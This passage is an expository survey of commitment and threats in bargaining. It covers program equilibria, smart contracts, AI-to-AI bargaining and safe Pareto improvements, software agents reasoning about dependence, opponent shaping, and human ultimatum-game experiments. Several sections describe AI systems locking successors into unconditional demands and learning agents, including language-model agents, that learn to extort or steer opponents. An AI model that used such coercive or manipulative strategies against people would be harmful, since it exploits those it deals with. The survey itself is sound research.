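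The program is fragile, since a single extra space in one copy would make both defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) analyzes a sturdier program, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two copies of it cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each has to prove that the other cooperates before it cooperates itself.

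*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) covers programs that run each other instead of searching for proofs. With a small probability, say 5%, such a program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. The simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but the chain ends after 20 steps on average. If a program always defects, this one cooperates with it only 5% of the time, so the defector earns about $51,000 on average instead of the $1,000,000 from cooperating.

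Each of these programs needs information about how the other one works. Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments in which programs had only partial information about each other, and found that more cooperation survived when the programs had more information.

### Why the same programs support extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Bargaining is harder because the two sides disagree about which agreement to reach, and program games support nearly every possible agreement as an equilibrium.

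Suppose two sides are dividing $100 and get nothing if their demands add up to more. Side 1 hands in program A, which demands $90 if side 2 has handed in program B, and $100 otherwise. Side 2 hands in program B, which demands $10 if side 1 has handed in program A, and $100 otherwise. Neither side can gain by switching programs, because the other side's program would then demand all $100 and leave it with nothing. The same construction works for an equal split, or for $10 to side 1 and $90 to side 2.

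*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) summarizes the general result that program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. These outcomes include extortion. In the earlier example, Alice can pay $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000. Her program could leave the button alone if Bob's program pays her $9,000, and press it otherwise. Bob's program could pay $9,000 to that program and nothing to any other. Neither gains by switching programs, since Bob would lose all his money and Alice would lose the payment. But it is also an equilibrium for Bob to submit a program that never pays and Alice to submit one that never presses the button.

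Programs make a threat credible because Bob can read Alice's code and see that it will press the button, but that doesn't settle who gives way.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how conditional commitments can lead to failure. In its example, two people have AI assistants schedule a meeting, which happens only if both assistants choose the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to person 1 and 1 to person 2, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Each person believes the other has probably submitted a program that asks for its owner's favorite slot but yields to a program that never changes its demand. Each therefore does best by submitting a program that always demands their own favorite slot. Both do so, and they don't meet. The programs can read each other perfectly, but by then neither person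 can replace theirs.

### Contracts that nobody can withdraw

A program commits its owner only if the owner can't take it back. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Once deployed, it runs as written unless its code allows changes, so a smart contract with no exit clause is an inescapable commitment, and credible to anyone who can read it. Schelling's house buyer could use one to hold his $5,000 stake, and the seller would have no third party to bribe. However, a smart contract can control only what is on the blockchain, such as the buyer's deposit, so it can't enforce a commitment to keep an army at home.

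According to *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021), a player who can deploy a contract becomes a Stackelberg leader, someone who commits before the others respond. The contract can commit the player to a single action or to a response for each action the others might take.

The order matters even more if an early contract can also respond to later contracts. Suppose two sellers have identical items that cost them nothing, and a buyer would pay up to $100 for one. Normally, the sellers would undercut each other until the price was close to zero. If seller 1 commits unconditionally to charging $100, seller 2 can charge $99 and take the sale. But seller 1 could instead deploy a contract that charges $100 if seller 2 stays out of the market and gives the item away if seller 2 competes, so seller 2 earns nothing either way. The contract could also rule out selling to a buyer who has committed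 to paying less than $100, so the buyer gains nothing from such a commitment.

*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes a "Stackelberg attack" of this kind on a market with several vendors. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available to someone who controls the order of transactions on a blockchain.) In one equilibrium, the first vendor to commit gets the full value of the item and everyone else gets nothing. The others accept this only because they would also get nothing by resisting. In the example with two sellers, a small payment from the buyer might therefore persuade seller 2 to compete.

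Neither side has this advantage when both submit their programs at the same time. If they commit in turn, conditional commitments can make the first mover stronger, because it can commit to punishing others for making commitments of their own.

### Committing before the other side's program is known

In practice, agents may commit at different times and in several steps. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) presents a model that allows for this. The model divides the bargaining between two AI systems at the moment when each first knows which single program the other has committed to.

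After that moment, each system's program determines what it demands and what it will do if talks fail, and the systems tell each other both. If the demands are compatible, the systems divide the resource accordingly. If not, each does what it said it would, such as walking away or fighting. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept this, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if it doesn't get it.

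Much of the strategy comes before that moment. A system can commit partially, fixing some things early and leaving the rest until it has learned more. For instance, it can rule out any deal that gives it less than half, or hand its decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory. It can also spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit.

A system can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Suppose it wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove to its rival that it will. In the meantime, the rival might commit to a high demand, which makes sense only if the rival expects the system to learn of it and give way. The system can visibly close the channel to show that such a demand would have no effect. But the rival might do the same, and then both would commit without knowing what the other has done.

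DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example of how this could go wrong. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in their demands during that delay. The demands total 120%, and neither successor can back down. Both commitments would have been credible, but each side learned of the other's too late to respond.

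Two systems would avoid a fight if each demanded 60% unless the other had made an incompatible demand, and in that case accepted 40%. But against a program with this exception, a rival does best to demand 60% unconditionally, so each system may leave the exception out. Choosing between a firm program and a flexible one is then another game of Chicken.

DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* that looking before committing has a similar drawback. A system that could look up its rival's program on a trusted server before choosing its own could avoid a clash. But the rival's program might demand more from any system that looks first, because such a system probably intends to adapt to what it finds.

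Suppose looking first would leave the system with 40% of the resource, while a fight would leave it with the equivalent of 10%. If it instead commits blindly to demanding 60%, it gets 60% if the rival's demand is compatible and 10% if not. Committing blindly is better on average if the chance of a fight is below

(60 − 40) / (60 − 10) = 40%.

This is Ellsberg's critical risk applied to a demand instead of a threat. Both systems may wrongly estimate that the chance is below 40%.

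DiGiovanni therefore doesn't assume that the systems reach a Nash equilibrium. That would normally require each to predict the other's program correctly, and they have a reason to commit before they know enough to make that prediction. They could try to predict each other from past behavior, but their earlier dealings may have involved much lower stakes. Each could also ask what it would do in the other's place, but this works only if they reason in very similar ways. Two agents can share a decision theory and still describe the problem differently or notice different evidence.

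This argument shows how capable agents could clash, but not how often they would. The model also assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither side has private information, and that only two agents interact at a time, so it doesn't explicitly cover reputations. It allows for so many beliefs and kinds of commitment that it makes few definite predictions.

### Making a clash less harmful

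Agents that can't be sure of making compatible demands can still try to limit the damage when their demands conflict. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. It is called "safe" because this holds in every case, not just on average.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army to claim it. If both send armies, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one does, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries trust their commissions to choose well but can't predict what the commissions will choose.

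Under the improvement, both countries rule out armies, so a commission can claim the desert only by sending the country's leader. The countries also tell their commissions to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The table lists country 1's payoff first.

| Commissions' choices | Payoffs the commissions use | What the countries get with armies | What the countries get without armies |
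|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only country 1 claims | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only country 2 claims | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions use the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a harmless dispute replaces war. If each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, for example, war would have broken out one time in 16, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities to see that the change can't leave them worse off.

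The commissions have to use the false payoff for a clash. With the real payoffs, each country would do better by claiming the desert whatever the other did, so both would claim it and each would get 1. A country that expected to take the desert unopposed and get 2 would then be worse off and have a reason to refuse.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same payoff structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the second assumption can fail if the names or context of the options matter. For example, people who know that nobody will die may find it hard to bargain as cautiously as they would if war were possible.

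Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's, since otherwise one could give up its army and the other could invade. Each can instruct its commission to play the new game if the other has given a matching instruction, and to claim the desert with an army if not. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be achieved in some program equilibrium, provided that the original way of playing gives each side at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In a later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they consider a third party that chooses which game the others will play.

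The countries could instead try to agree on how to divide the desert. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar announcement *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) points out that the countries might disagree about what would happen without an agreement, or hide what they expect in order to get better terms. The safe improvement avoids both problems because it leaves each country's chances of getting the desert unchanged.

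### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to agents that choose their own programs. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, its default, and works in three steps:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they do what their defaults would have done.

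In the scheduling example, both programs could agree to meet in slot 3 whenever their demands clash. Each program would still demand its owner's favorite slot by default, but a clash would give each side 1 instead of 0.

A harsher example comes from DiGiovanni's research agenda, in which two agents negotiate over the values of a future AI system. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fight for control if talks fail, but they avoid the worst outcome by agreeing not to use the device.

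Two renegotiation programs might propose different improvements, which would bring back the original disagreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each side name a set of outcomes it would accept in place of a clash, and let that set depend on the other side's program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap.

They show that, under certain assumptions, each side is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum payoff. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one side better off without hurting the other. Each side's minimum is

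the lowest payoff that it gets in any efficient outcome.

This is roughly what a side would get by conceding completely. In the scheduling example it is 1 for each person. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, it is −1 for each driver, compared with −100 for a crash.

A side can accept this much without giving the other side a reason to provoke a clash, because the other side would get no more from the clash than from giving in. A more generous fallback might encourage the other side to hold out.

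The guarantee is useful against threats and wars but can be worthless in ordinary haggling. If two sides are dividing $100 and get nothing without a deal, some efficient outcomes leave one side with nothing, so the guaranteed minimum is zero, no better than having no deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the sides can't in general be guaranteed more than the minimum, because some beliefs would lead them to reject anything better.

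Their proof assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, choose their programs independently, and can verify how the other's program would have responded to a different one. Each side must also be certain that the other won't punish it for offering the fallback. This last assumption is questionable for the program they published, which offers the fallback even to a side that has started to bargain harder. DiGiovanni thinks withholding the fallback from such a side should be an easy fix, but says it still needs checking.

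### Promises that others can check afterwards

Oesterheld and Conitzer's countries must be sure that the commissions treat a clash between leaders as a war. This is hard to verify, especially if the decision takes place in someone's head. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for improvements that rely only on promises whose violation others could observe afterwards. A court could enforce such promises, or people could keep them to protect their reputations.

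The simplest commitment is a promise not to use certain options. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob. She can hide loopholes in the fine print, so he insists on a simple contract, which leaves both of them less flexibility. If she publicly promises not to use loopholes, he can accept a more complicated contract. With the payoffs in the example, each of them gains exactly one point, whatever they then demand. Bob can check the finished contract to see whether she kept her promise.

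A token game lets the sides play a harmless version of their dispute and then act on the result. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries both claim a newly navigable seaway, and each can make its claim by announcement or by sending its navy. They agree to write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same time. They then pick what they will actually do by a lottery whose probabilities depend on what they wrote.

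| Choices | Payoffs without tokens | Average payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Country 1 sends navy, country 2 announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Country 1 announces, country 2 sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the countries should make the same choices as they would without tokens, and neither is worse off in any row. If both write that they will send their navies, the lottery gives them equal chances of war and joint control. Joint control is worth 2 to each, so each gets −4 on average. The improvement can't remove war altogether, because sending the navy would then be more attractive and the countries might choose differently.

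This works because even the one-sided outcomes, such as (5, 0), can be improved on. If the countries also contest each other's established waters, one can get 8 while the other loses 1, and a lottery over which of them gets the 8 can give them (5, 2) on average. In ordinary Chicken, by contrast, when one driver holds firm and the other yields, neither can do better without the other doing worse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that token games can't provide a safe improvement when a two-player game already has two or more such outcomes.

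Players can do more if they can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, because they can then agree to replace only the wasteful outcomes. The agreement doesn't affect their original choices, which are already fixed. In Chicken, two drivers who would both have held firm could toss a coin instead. Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that credibly revealing defaults is a strong requirement. A player who has already said that they will follow the recommendation of a forthcoming report might meet it.

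### Who might refuse

An agent may refuse an improvement that seems to leave everyone better off, because making a fight less harmful can make the other side more willing to risk one. In the earlier example, a system that would get 40% of the resource by looking first was willing to demand 60% blindly if the chance of a fight was below 40%. If an improvement raises the value of a fight from 10% of the resource to 30%, the system will take the risk as long as that chance is below two thirds. Its rival may then prefer to do without the improvement.

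The rival could agree to take part only if the system's demands are the same as they would have been without the rival's participation. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence, but points out that it may not be enough. A system might demand 60% because it expects the rival to take part, and then stick to that demand whether or not the rival does. If it had known from the start that the rival wouldn't take part, it would have demanded only 50%. A stricter condition would require the system to demand what it would have demanded with that knowledge. Researchers haven't settled which of the two conditions agents would insist on.

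Some agents may also worry that a bargainer who doesn't take part might treat willingness to join as a sign of softness and demand more from anyone who shows it. Other bargainers may accept the general idea but insist on different improvements, each favoring the one who proposes it.

A side might refuse a safe improvement if it expects to win outright with a different commitment. For example, a country that can commit to sending its army before the other has done anything may prefer to do that and take the whole desert. A safe improvement is better than the original way of playing, but not necessarily better than every other commitment. In discussing improvements that one side can make alone, Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other side may be committed to resisting such tricks, or may want a reputation for resisting coercion.

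Finally, an earlier commitment may prevent an agent from accepting an improvement. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. This precaution is sensible, but if a war left nobody to give approval, it could stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal, an added goal that would divert threats to a harmless target. An AI system creates the same problem if it locks its successor into an unconditional demand without a renegotiation clause.

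## Simulations: software agents that represent who depends on whom

In most of the models so far, each side knows what the other stands to gain or lose. A software agent that joins a network of strangers has to work out who needs whom. Researchers have built agents that do this since the 1990s. Others have since built agents that also infer what a partner wants, or influence what that partner learns.

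### Dependence networks

Sichman, Conte and colleagues (1994), in *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks*, had each agent work out who needs whom from simple records. An agent records the goals and plans of every agent it knows of, along with the actions each can perform and the resources each controls. It then checks what each of its own plans requires. If it can carry out a plan alone, it needs nobody for that goal. If it lacks something that another agent can provide, it depends on that agent. If nobody can provide it, the plan is impossible for now.

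The agent then checks whether the other agent also depends on it. If not, the dependence is one-sided. If they need each other for the same goal, it is mutual, and they have a reason to cooperate. If they need each other for different goals, it is reciprocal, and they have a reason to trade.

*DEPINT* (Sichman 1998) uses the example of a research laboratory. The table shows three of its members, here called T (telecommunications), S (signal processing) and M (multi-agent systems).

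| Researcher | Needs | Who can provide it | What the researcher can offer them |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | A review of a signal-processing paper | S | A review that S needs |
| S | A review of a telecommunications paper | T | A review that T needs |
| M | Typesetting for two papers | T or S | Nothing they need |

T and S depend on each other, so each can demand a review in return for giving one. If either withholds help, the other can do the same. M depends on both T and S but has no skill to withhold from them, so both can ask M for payment.

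How much T can charge depends on whether M has an alternative. Suppose a finished paper is worth $200 to M and typesetting it costs T $20 worth of time. If nobody else could do the work, splitting the $180 gain equally would give a price of $110. But if S is willing to do it for $50, T cannot charge more than that, which is the outside option principle again. T can still announce that it won't work for less than $110, but M loses nothing by ignoring this and hiring S.

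A dependence network lists such alternatives, but it doesn't record how badly an agent wants something, which is the other factor in Emerson's theory of power. The exchange between T and S looks equal even if S would lose a job without the review and T would hardly notice if the exchange fell through. The network therefore shows who can make a demand, but not how large the demand can be.

The laboratory also has a junior member, J, who wants to write the same paper as M and can typeset, but has no plan for writing it. M can see that they need each other for the same goal. Sichman's rule for choosing partners favors J over T and S, because a partner who wants the same result has less reason to take M's help and give nothing back.

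J, however, has no plan and so cannot see that it needs M. Sichman calls a dependence "locally believed" if an agent can infer it only from its own plans, and "mutually believed" if the other agent's plans imply it too. M gains nothing by threatening to withhold a section that J doesn't know it needs, so M would have to explain the plan before making the threat.

Agents can also be wrong about each other. *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency* shows that when two agents infer different dependences between them, their records of each other may be inconsistent. In Sichman's system, an agent may discover such a mistake when it proposes a plan and the other agent replies that it can't do its part.

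But Sichman also assumes that agents never deliberately give false information, so an agent cannot bluff by inventing another supplier or pretending that it doesn't need help. The system is a better test of whether agents can find partners than of whether they can withstand pressure.

### Power in joint plans

In the example, M can manage without T or without S, but not without both (if J is unavailable). If T and S agree not to undercut each other, they can again charge M $110, so a substitute weakens a threat only if it acts independently of the threatener. *Power, Dependence and Stability in Multiagent Plans* (Brainov and Sandholm, 1999) extends dependence networks to cover an agent that depends on a group, as M does here, and a group that depends on an agent.

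Brainov and Sandholm explain power by how agents' plans relate, and give conditions under which a joint plan is stable. The order of the steps can matter a lot. Suppose T reviews S's paper in March and S is to review T's in April. By then, S no longer needs T and can demand something extra before starting. They could avoid this by exchanging half a review at a time, so each still needs the other until near the end. They could also agree on a penalty for dropping out, as in the leveled commitment contracts Sandholm helped design.

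*Dependence in games and dependence games* connects this work to game theory by defining dependence in terms of best responses and dominant strategies (strategies that are best whatever the other players do). It uses this definition to describe games in which a group can force an outcome only if its members depend on one another. T and S could form such a group, but M's own skills would not qualify M to join it.

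### Threatening to do nothing

T's refusal to typeset is a passive threat, because T threatens only to do nothing. In *Passive threats among agents in state oriented domains*, Weinberger and Rosenschein (2004) studied passive threats between agents that each want to bring the world into a certain state. Their model does not need the extra assumptions about the environment that earlier models of threats between such agents needed.

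Suppose two robots both want a blocked doorway cleared. Clearing it is worth 12 units of effort to robot 1 and 9 to robot 2, and it takes 10 units in total, however they divide the work. If the doorway would stay blocked without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution gives each robot a net gain of 5.5 units. Robot 1 does 6.5 units of the work and robot 2 does 3.5.

But robot 2 can announce that it will do nothing. Robot 1 then clears the doorway alone, because it gains 2 by doing so and nothing by leaving it blocked. Robot 2 gets the full 9 without doing any work. Robot 2 needs no commitment device, because it would never spend 10 on something worth 9 to it. In Schelling's terms, its announcement is a warning. Robot 1 could make the same announcement, but robot 2 would have reason to doubt it, since robot 1 would rather clear the doorway alone than leave it blocked.

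A threat of harm needs a means of hurting the target and something that binds the threatener to use it. Every agent can do nothing, usually at no loss to itself. If an agent would prefer to do nothing anyway, its threat to do so is believable without a binding promise.

A passive threat can take away only what the target would have gained from the threatener's help, so it is useless against a target that can get the same help elsewhere, and it can't leave the target worse off than if the threatener had never existed. For that reason it often looks more like hard bargaining than extortion, although a passer-by who demands $1,000 to save a drowning child is also threatening only to do nothing.

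### Agents that model the other side's reasoning

A dependence network describes what another agent needs and can do, but not how it reasons. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and want. An agent can apply it repeatedly, for instance by considering what its partner believes about the agent's goals. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) uses simulations of Colored Trails, a trading game on a board of 25 colored tiles, to find out when this helps.

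Two players start in the center, each with four colored chips and a secret goal at least three steps away. To move onto a tile, a player must hand in a chip of the same color. Each step toward the goal earns 100 points, reaching it earns another 500, and each unused chip is worth 50. The players take turns proposing a trade until one accepts or walks away, and each loses a point every round.

A zero-order agent has no theory of mind and learns which offers its partner tends to accept. A first-order agent imagines itself in its partner's position, which lets it infer the partner's goal from the partner's offers. A second-order agent also considers what its offers will lead its partner to infer, so it can use them to reveal its goal or to mislead.

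In *Higher-order theory of mind in negotiations under incomplete information*, an earlier version of the study, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij give an example of an agent misleading its partner. The agent has a black chip that its partner seems to want. It makes an offer in which it keeps the chip, so that the partner will think it values the chip too and give up more to get it.

Each agent also has a learning speed from 0 to 1, which determines how much the other side's responses change its expectations. An agent with a learning speed of zero never adjusts its expectations, so it repeats its offer until its partner makes an acceptable one. It behaves much like the driver who has thrown away the steering wheel, though it has made no formal commitment.

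Two zero-order agents with a learning speed of about 0.2 do well, gaining over 400 points between them in 4.4 turns on average. But each would gain more by adjusting less, if the other still adjusted. If neither adjusts at all and neither accepts the other's first offer, they never agree. The simulation stops them after 100 rounds, by which time each has lost 100 points.

A first-order agent prevents this deadlock. It works out what a stubborn partner wants and finds a trade that suits them both, but the partner gets the larger share. Second-order reasoning doesn't help here, since de Weerd and colleagues saw no difference between the results of first-order and second-order agents against zero-order ones. The first-order agent's smaller share resembles the danger Kokotajlo described, in which an agent loses out because it understands the other side well enough to give way.

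Second-order reasoning does help against partners that also have a theory of mind. A second-order agent typically gets more than a first-order one, whatever their learning speeds. Two second-order agents divide the gains fairly evenly, and the learning speed that is best for each also gives the highest combined score. That score is still lower than the best that zero-order agents reach, partly because second-order agents spend rounds making offers they expect the other to reject.

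De Weerd and colleagues also had 27 students play 24 games each against these agents. On average, the students scored 60 points more than zero-order agents and 50 points less than first-order ones, and their scores didn't differ significantly from those of second-order agents. The students evidently didn't exploit first-order agents the way stubborn software had.

*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) measures the value of each extra level of theory of mind in a different version of the game. Two agents compete to trade with a third, the responder. Each competitor makes one offer, and the responder takes the better one or neither. All three can see everyone's goals and chips. The agents practice for 1,000 games before playing one that counts, and the results are averages over 5,000 runs.

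When the board and goals stay the same, a zero-order agent gains 14.8 points on average against a zero-order competitor, and a first-order agent gains 16.8. Higher orders of reasoning add nothing against a zero-order competitor. If the competitor has a theory of mind, second- and third-order reasoning bring further gains, but fourth-order reasoning does not.

When the board, chips and goals change every game, the advantage of first-order reasoning is much larger. Against a zero-order competitor, a zero-order agent gains nothing and a first-order agent gains 22.0 points. This is largely because the zero-order competitor does so badly that the first-order agent has no serious competition. A zero-order agent can't learn what the responder will accept on a board it has never seen, so it keeps asking for all the responder's chips.

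Reasoning more deeply about a competitor can also benefit someone else. On the unchanging board, two zero-order agents each gain 15.0 points and the responder gains 21.4. If both agents have second-order theory of mind, their average gain falls slightly to 14.4, while the responder's rises to 28.1 because they offer it more to outbid each other. The responder itself doesn't model anyone.

These experiments cover only mild pressure. A player can refuse to trade but cannot damage the other's position, apart from the small loss caused by extra rounds. The researchers also chose the scoring rules and gave all the agents a similar way of reasoning, so an agent can model others fairly well by imagining itself in their place. An agent might do worse against a partner that reasons in an unfamiliar way. Experiments with language models can avoid some of the guesswork about others by telling a model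 what its counterpart wants.

### Learning to extort

Agents that meet repeatedly can influence each other's learning as well as predict each other's choices. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, even if it remembers only the previous round.

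| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the player cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| The player cooperated and the opponent defected | 1/2 |
| The player defected and the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over many rounds, whatever the opponent does, the player's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. If the opponent always cooperates, the player still defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the opponent averages 1.91. If the opponent always defects, both end up with 1. The opponent's best response is therefore to cooperate every time.

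This amounts to a threat to keep defecting unless the opponent keeps cooperating. An opponent that always defects instead of giving in lowers the extorter's score by 2.73 points a round and its own by only 0.91. The threat can still work because the extorter follows its rule regardless. The extorter doesn't have to announce the threat, since an opponent that learns by trial and error will find that cooperating more raises its own score.

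An agent can also learn to put this kind of pressure on others. An ordinary learner changes its strategy in whatever way would improve its score if its opponent stayed the same. Two such learners usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that uses opponent shaping takes account of how its opponent will learn from what it does. If the two strategies are x and y, it tries to raise

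V(x, y + Δy),

where V is its own payoff and Δy is the change that the opponent will make after learning from x and y.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues published a method of this kind called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). Two agents that both used it learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and to answer defection with defection. But shaping can also lead to unfair results. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues trained an agent over many complete runs of an opponent's learning, treating each run as one long game. Against ordinary learners, the agent learned the kind of extortion Press and Dyson had described.

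Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi applied shaping to language-model agents in 2025, with a method called ShapeLLM. In Chicken and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their agents steered opponents into outcomes the agents could exploit. In games where the two sides' interests were closer, the same method helped them coordinate.

Such games offer only a couple of actions each round, with payoffs the researchers chose, and the opponents learn without considering that someone may be steering them. A shaper would have fewer ways to influence a language model whose parameters stay fixed between conversations, although the model might still adapt within a long conversation or through notes it keeps.

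Extortion is also less promising against an opponent that understands it. Press and Dyson compared this case to the ultimatum game, because the opponent can refuse an unequal split. Suppose an agent can either extort its opponents or cooperate with them, and all of them would cooperate with a fair partner. The agent scores 3 points a round from mutual cooperation. With extortion, it scores 3.73 against opponents that give in but only 1 against those that refuse, so extortion scores higher on average only if more than 73% give in.

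## Human evidence: bargaining experiments and threats between states

Experimenters can measure how often people give in to an unequal split. In theory, a responder in the ultimatum game who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, but many real responders reject low ones. Chlaß and Miettinen, summarizing earlier experiments, report that proposers offer 40% to 50% of the money on average and that responders are very likely to reject offers of 20% or less. Many people therefore carry out costly threats without being bound to do so. A commitment device can still help a responder by showing the proposer in advance which offers she will refuse.

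### Commitments that always hold

Chlaß and Miettinen tested such a device on 288 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs of students divided €12 in whole euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so agreeing gained the pair €10 in total. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and never met the same partner twice.

A third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the responder secretly set the lowest offer she would accept. Another third played a version in which the proposer saw her minimum before making his offer, and she could not lower it afterwards. The final third played a version in which both sides committed to a minimum at the same time, saw each other's, and then played the ultimatum game within those limits. If the two minimums added up to more than €12, there was no deal.

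If everyone cares only about money, commitment should reverse the outcome. In the ordinary game, the proposer takes all €12. A responder who can commit should demand €10, which leaves the proposer with the €2 he could get anyway. She should demand the same when he can commit too, because he does at least as well by waiting, offering exactly her minimum and keeping the rest.

| | Ultimatum game | Only responder commits | Both commit |
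|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's predicted payoff | €0 | €10 | €10 |
| What students typically did | Proposers offered about €4.80 | Most responders demanded €5 or €6 | By the end, nearly everyone demanded €5 or €6 |
| Responder's payoff in the last round, compared with the ultimatum game | – | €2.31 higher | €2.42 higher |
| Chance of agreement in the last round, compared with the ultimatum game | – | 21 points higher | 26 points higher |

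No responder committed to €10. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate that the average commitment was about €6.45. Responders used the device to get more than they would have without it, but they left most of its theoretical advantage unused. In the ultimatum game, seven of the 48 proposers were greedier, trying a total of 39 times to keep €10 or more for themselves.

When both sides could commit, proposers committed too, although they had no reason to. Both sides settled on half the money, so their commitments almost never clashed. Ellingsen and Miettinen's theory allows for this when commitments are free, but predicts that even a small cost would lead both sides to demand everything. Commitments were free in Jena, so the experiment doesn't test that prediction.

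In the late rounds of both commitment games, Chlaß and Miettinen found that students collected almost 100% of the available money. In the ultimatum game, proposers and responders went on losing money to rejected offers. The responders' gains from commitment did not come at the proposers' expense, because by the last round proposers earned about as much as they did in the ultimatum game. The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed. (The paper's conclusion says that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but its own test finds no difference.)

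### Why responders did not demand more

A preference for equal splits would explain modest commitments, but it should have restrained proposers in the ultimatum game just as much. Random mistakes could also make extreme demands unattractive, but they don't explain why proposers committed to demanding half when waiting was at least as good. Chlaß and Miettinen prefer two other explanations.

One explanation is reciprocity. Suppose a student becomes spiteful when the other side's move prevents him from getting half the money, and then values each euro the other loses at two thirds of a euro. If the responder commits to €7, the proposer can agree and get €5, or refuse and get €2. Refusing costs him €3 but costs her €7, which is worth about €4.67 to him, so he refuses. If she commits to €6, he can still get half, so he isn't spiteful and agrees, which makes €6 her best commitment.

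The same degree of spite leads to a different split in the ultimatum game. A responder offered €4 would lose €4 by rejecting it, but the proposer would lose €6, and that loss is worth exactly €4 to the responder. She is just willing to accept, so the proposer can keep €8. The two results differ because a proposer gets €2 even without a deal.

That €2 also complicates the comparison between the two roles. Chlaß and Miettinen describe the responders' commitments as less aggressive than the proposers' offers, and in total euros they were. A proposer who offered €4.80 kept €7.20, while responders demanded about €6.45. But the proposer would have received €2 without an agreement, so he claimed only €5.20 of the €10 that an agreement added. The responder would have received nothing without one, so the full €6.45 came out of that €10. By that measure, responders used their power at least as aggressively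 as proposers did, though both claimed far less than the full €10.

The other explanation is that people care about equal opportunities as well as equal money. In an ultimatum game, the proposer has a dozen possible offers, while the responder can only accept or reject. He may feel that he owes her something for this, and she may insist on it. A commitment takes options away from him, so each has less to complain about. The students took a test of moral reasoning after the bargaining. Responders in the ultimatum game who tended to argue from equal rights had set higher minimums, as this explanation predicts. Proposers who reasoned this way also demanded more at first, but the link weakened and then reversed as they gained experience, so the evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best.

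### Commitments that people can make weak

Every commitment in the Jena experiment was irrevocable, so students couldn't choose a weak one. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders announce a minimum and choose the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Suppose a responder announces a minimum of $6 and a penalty of $2. If the proposer offers $3, the responder keeps $1 by accepting and gets nothing by rejecting. A proposer who thinks she cares only about money can therefore ignore her minimum. For the minimum to be credible, the penalty has to be about as large.

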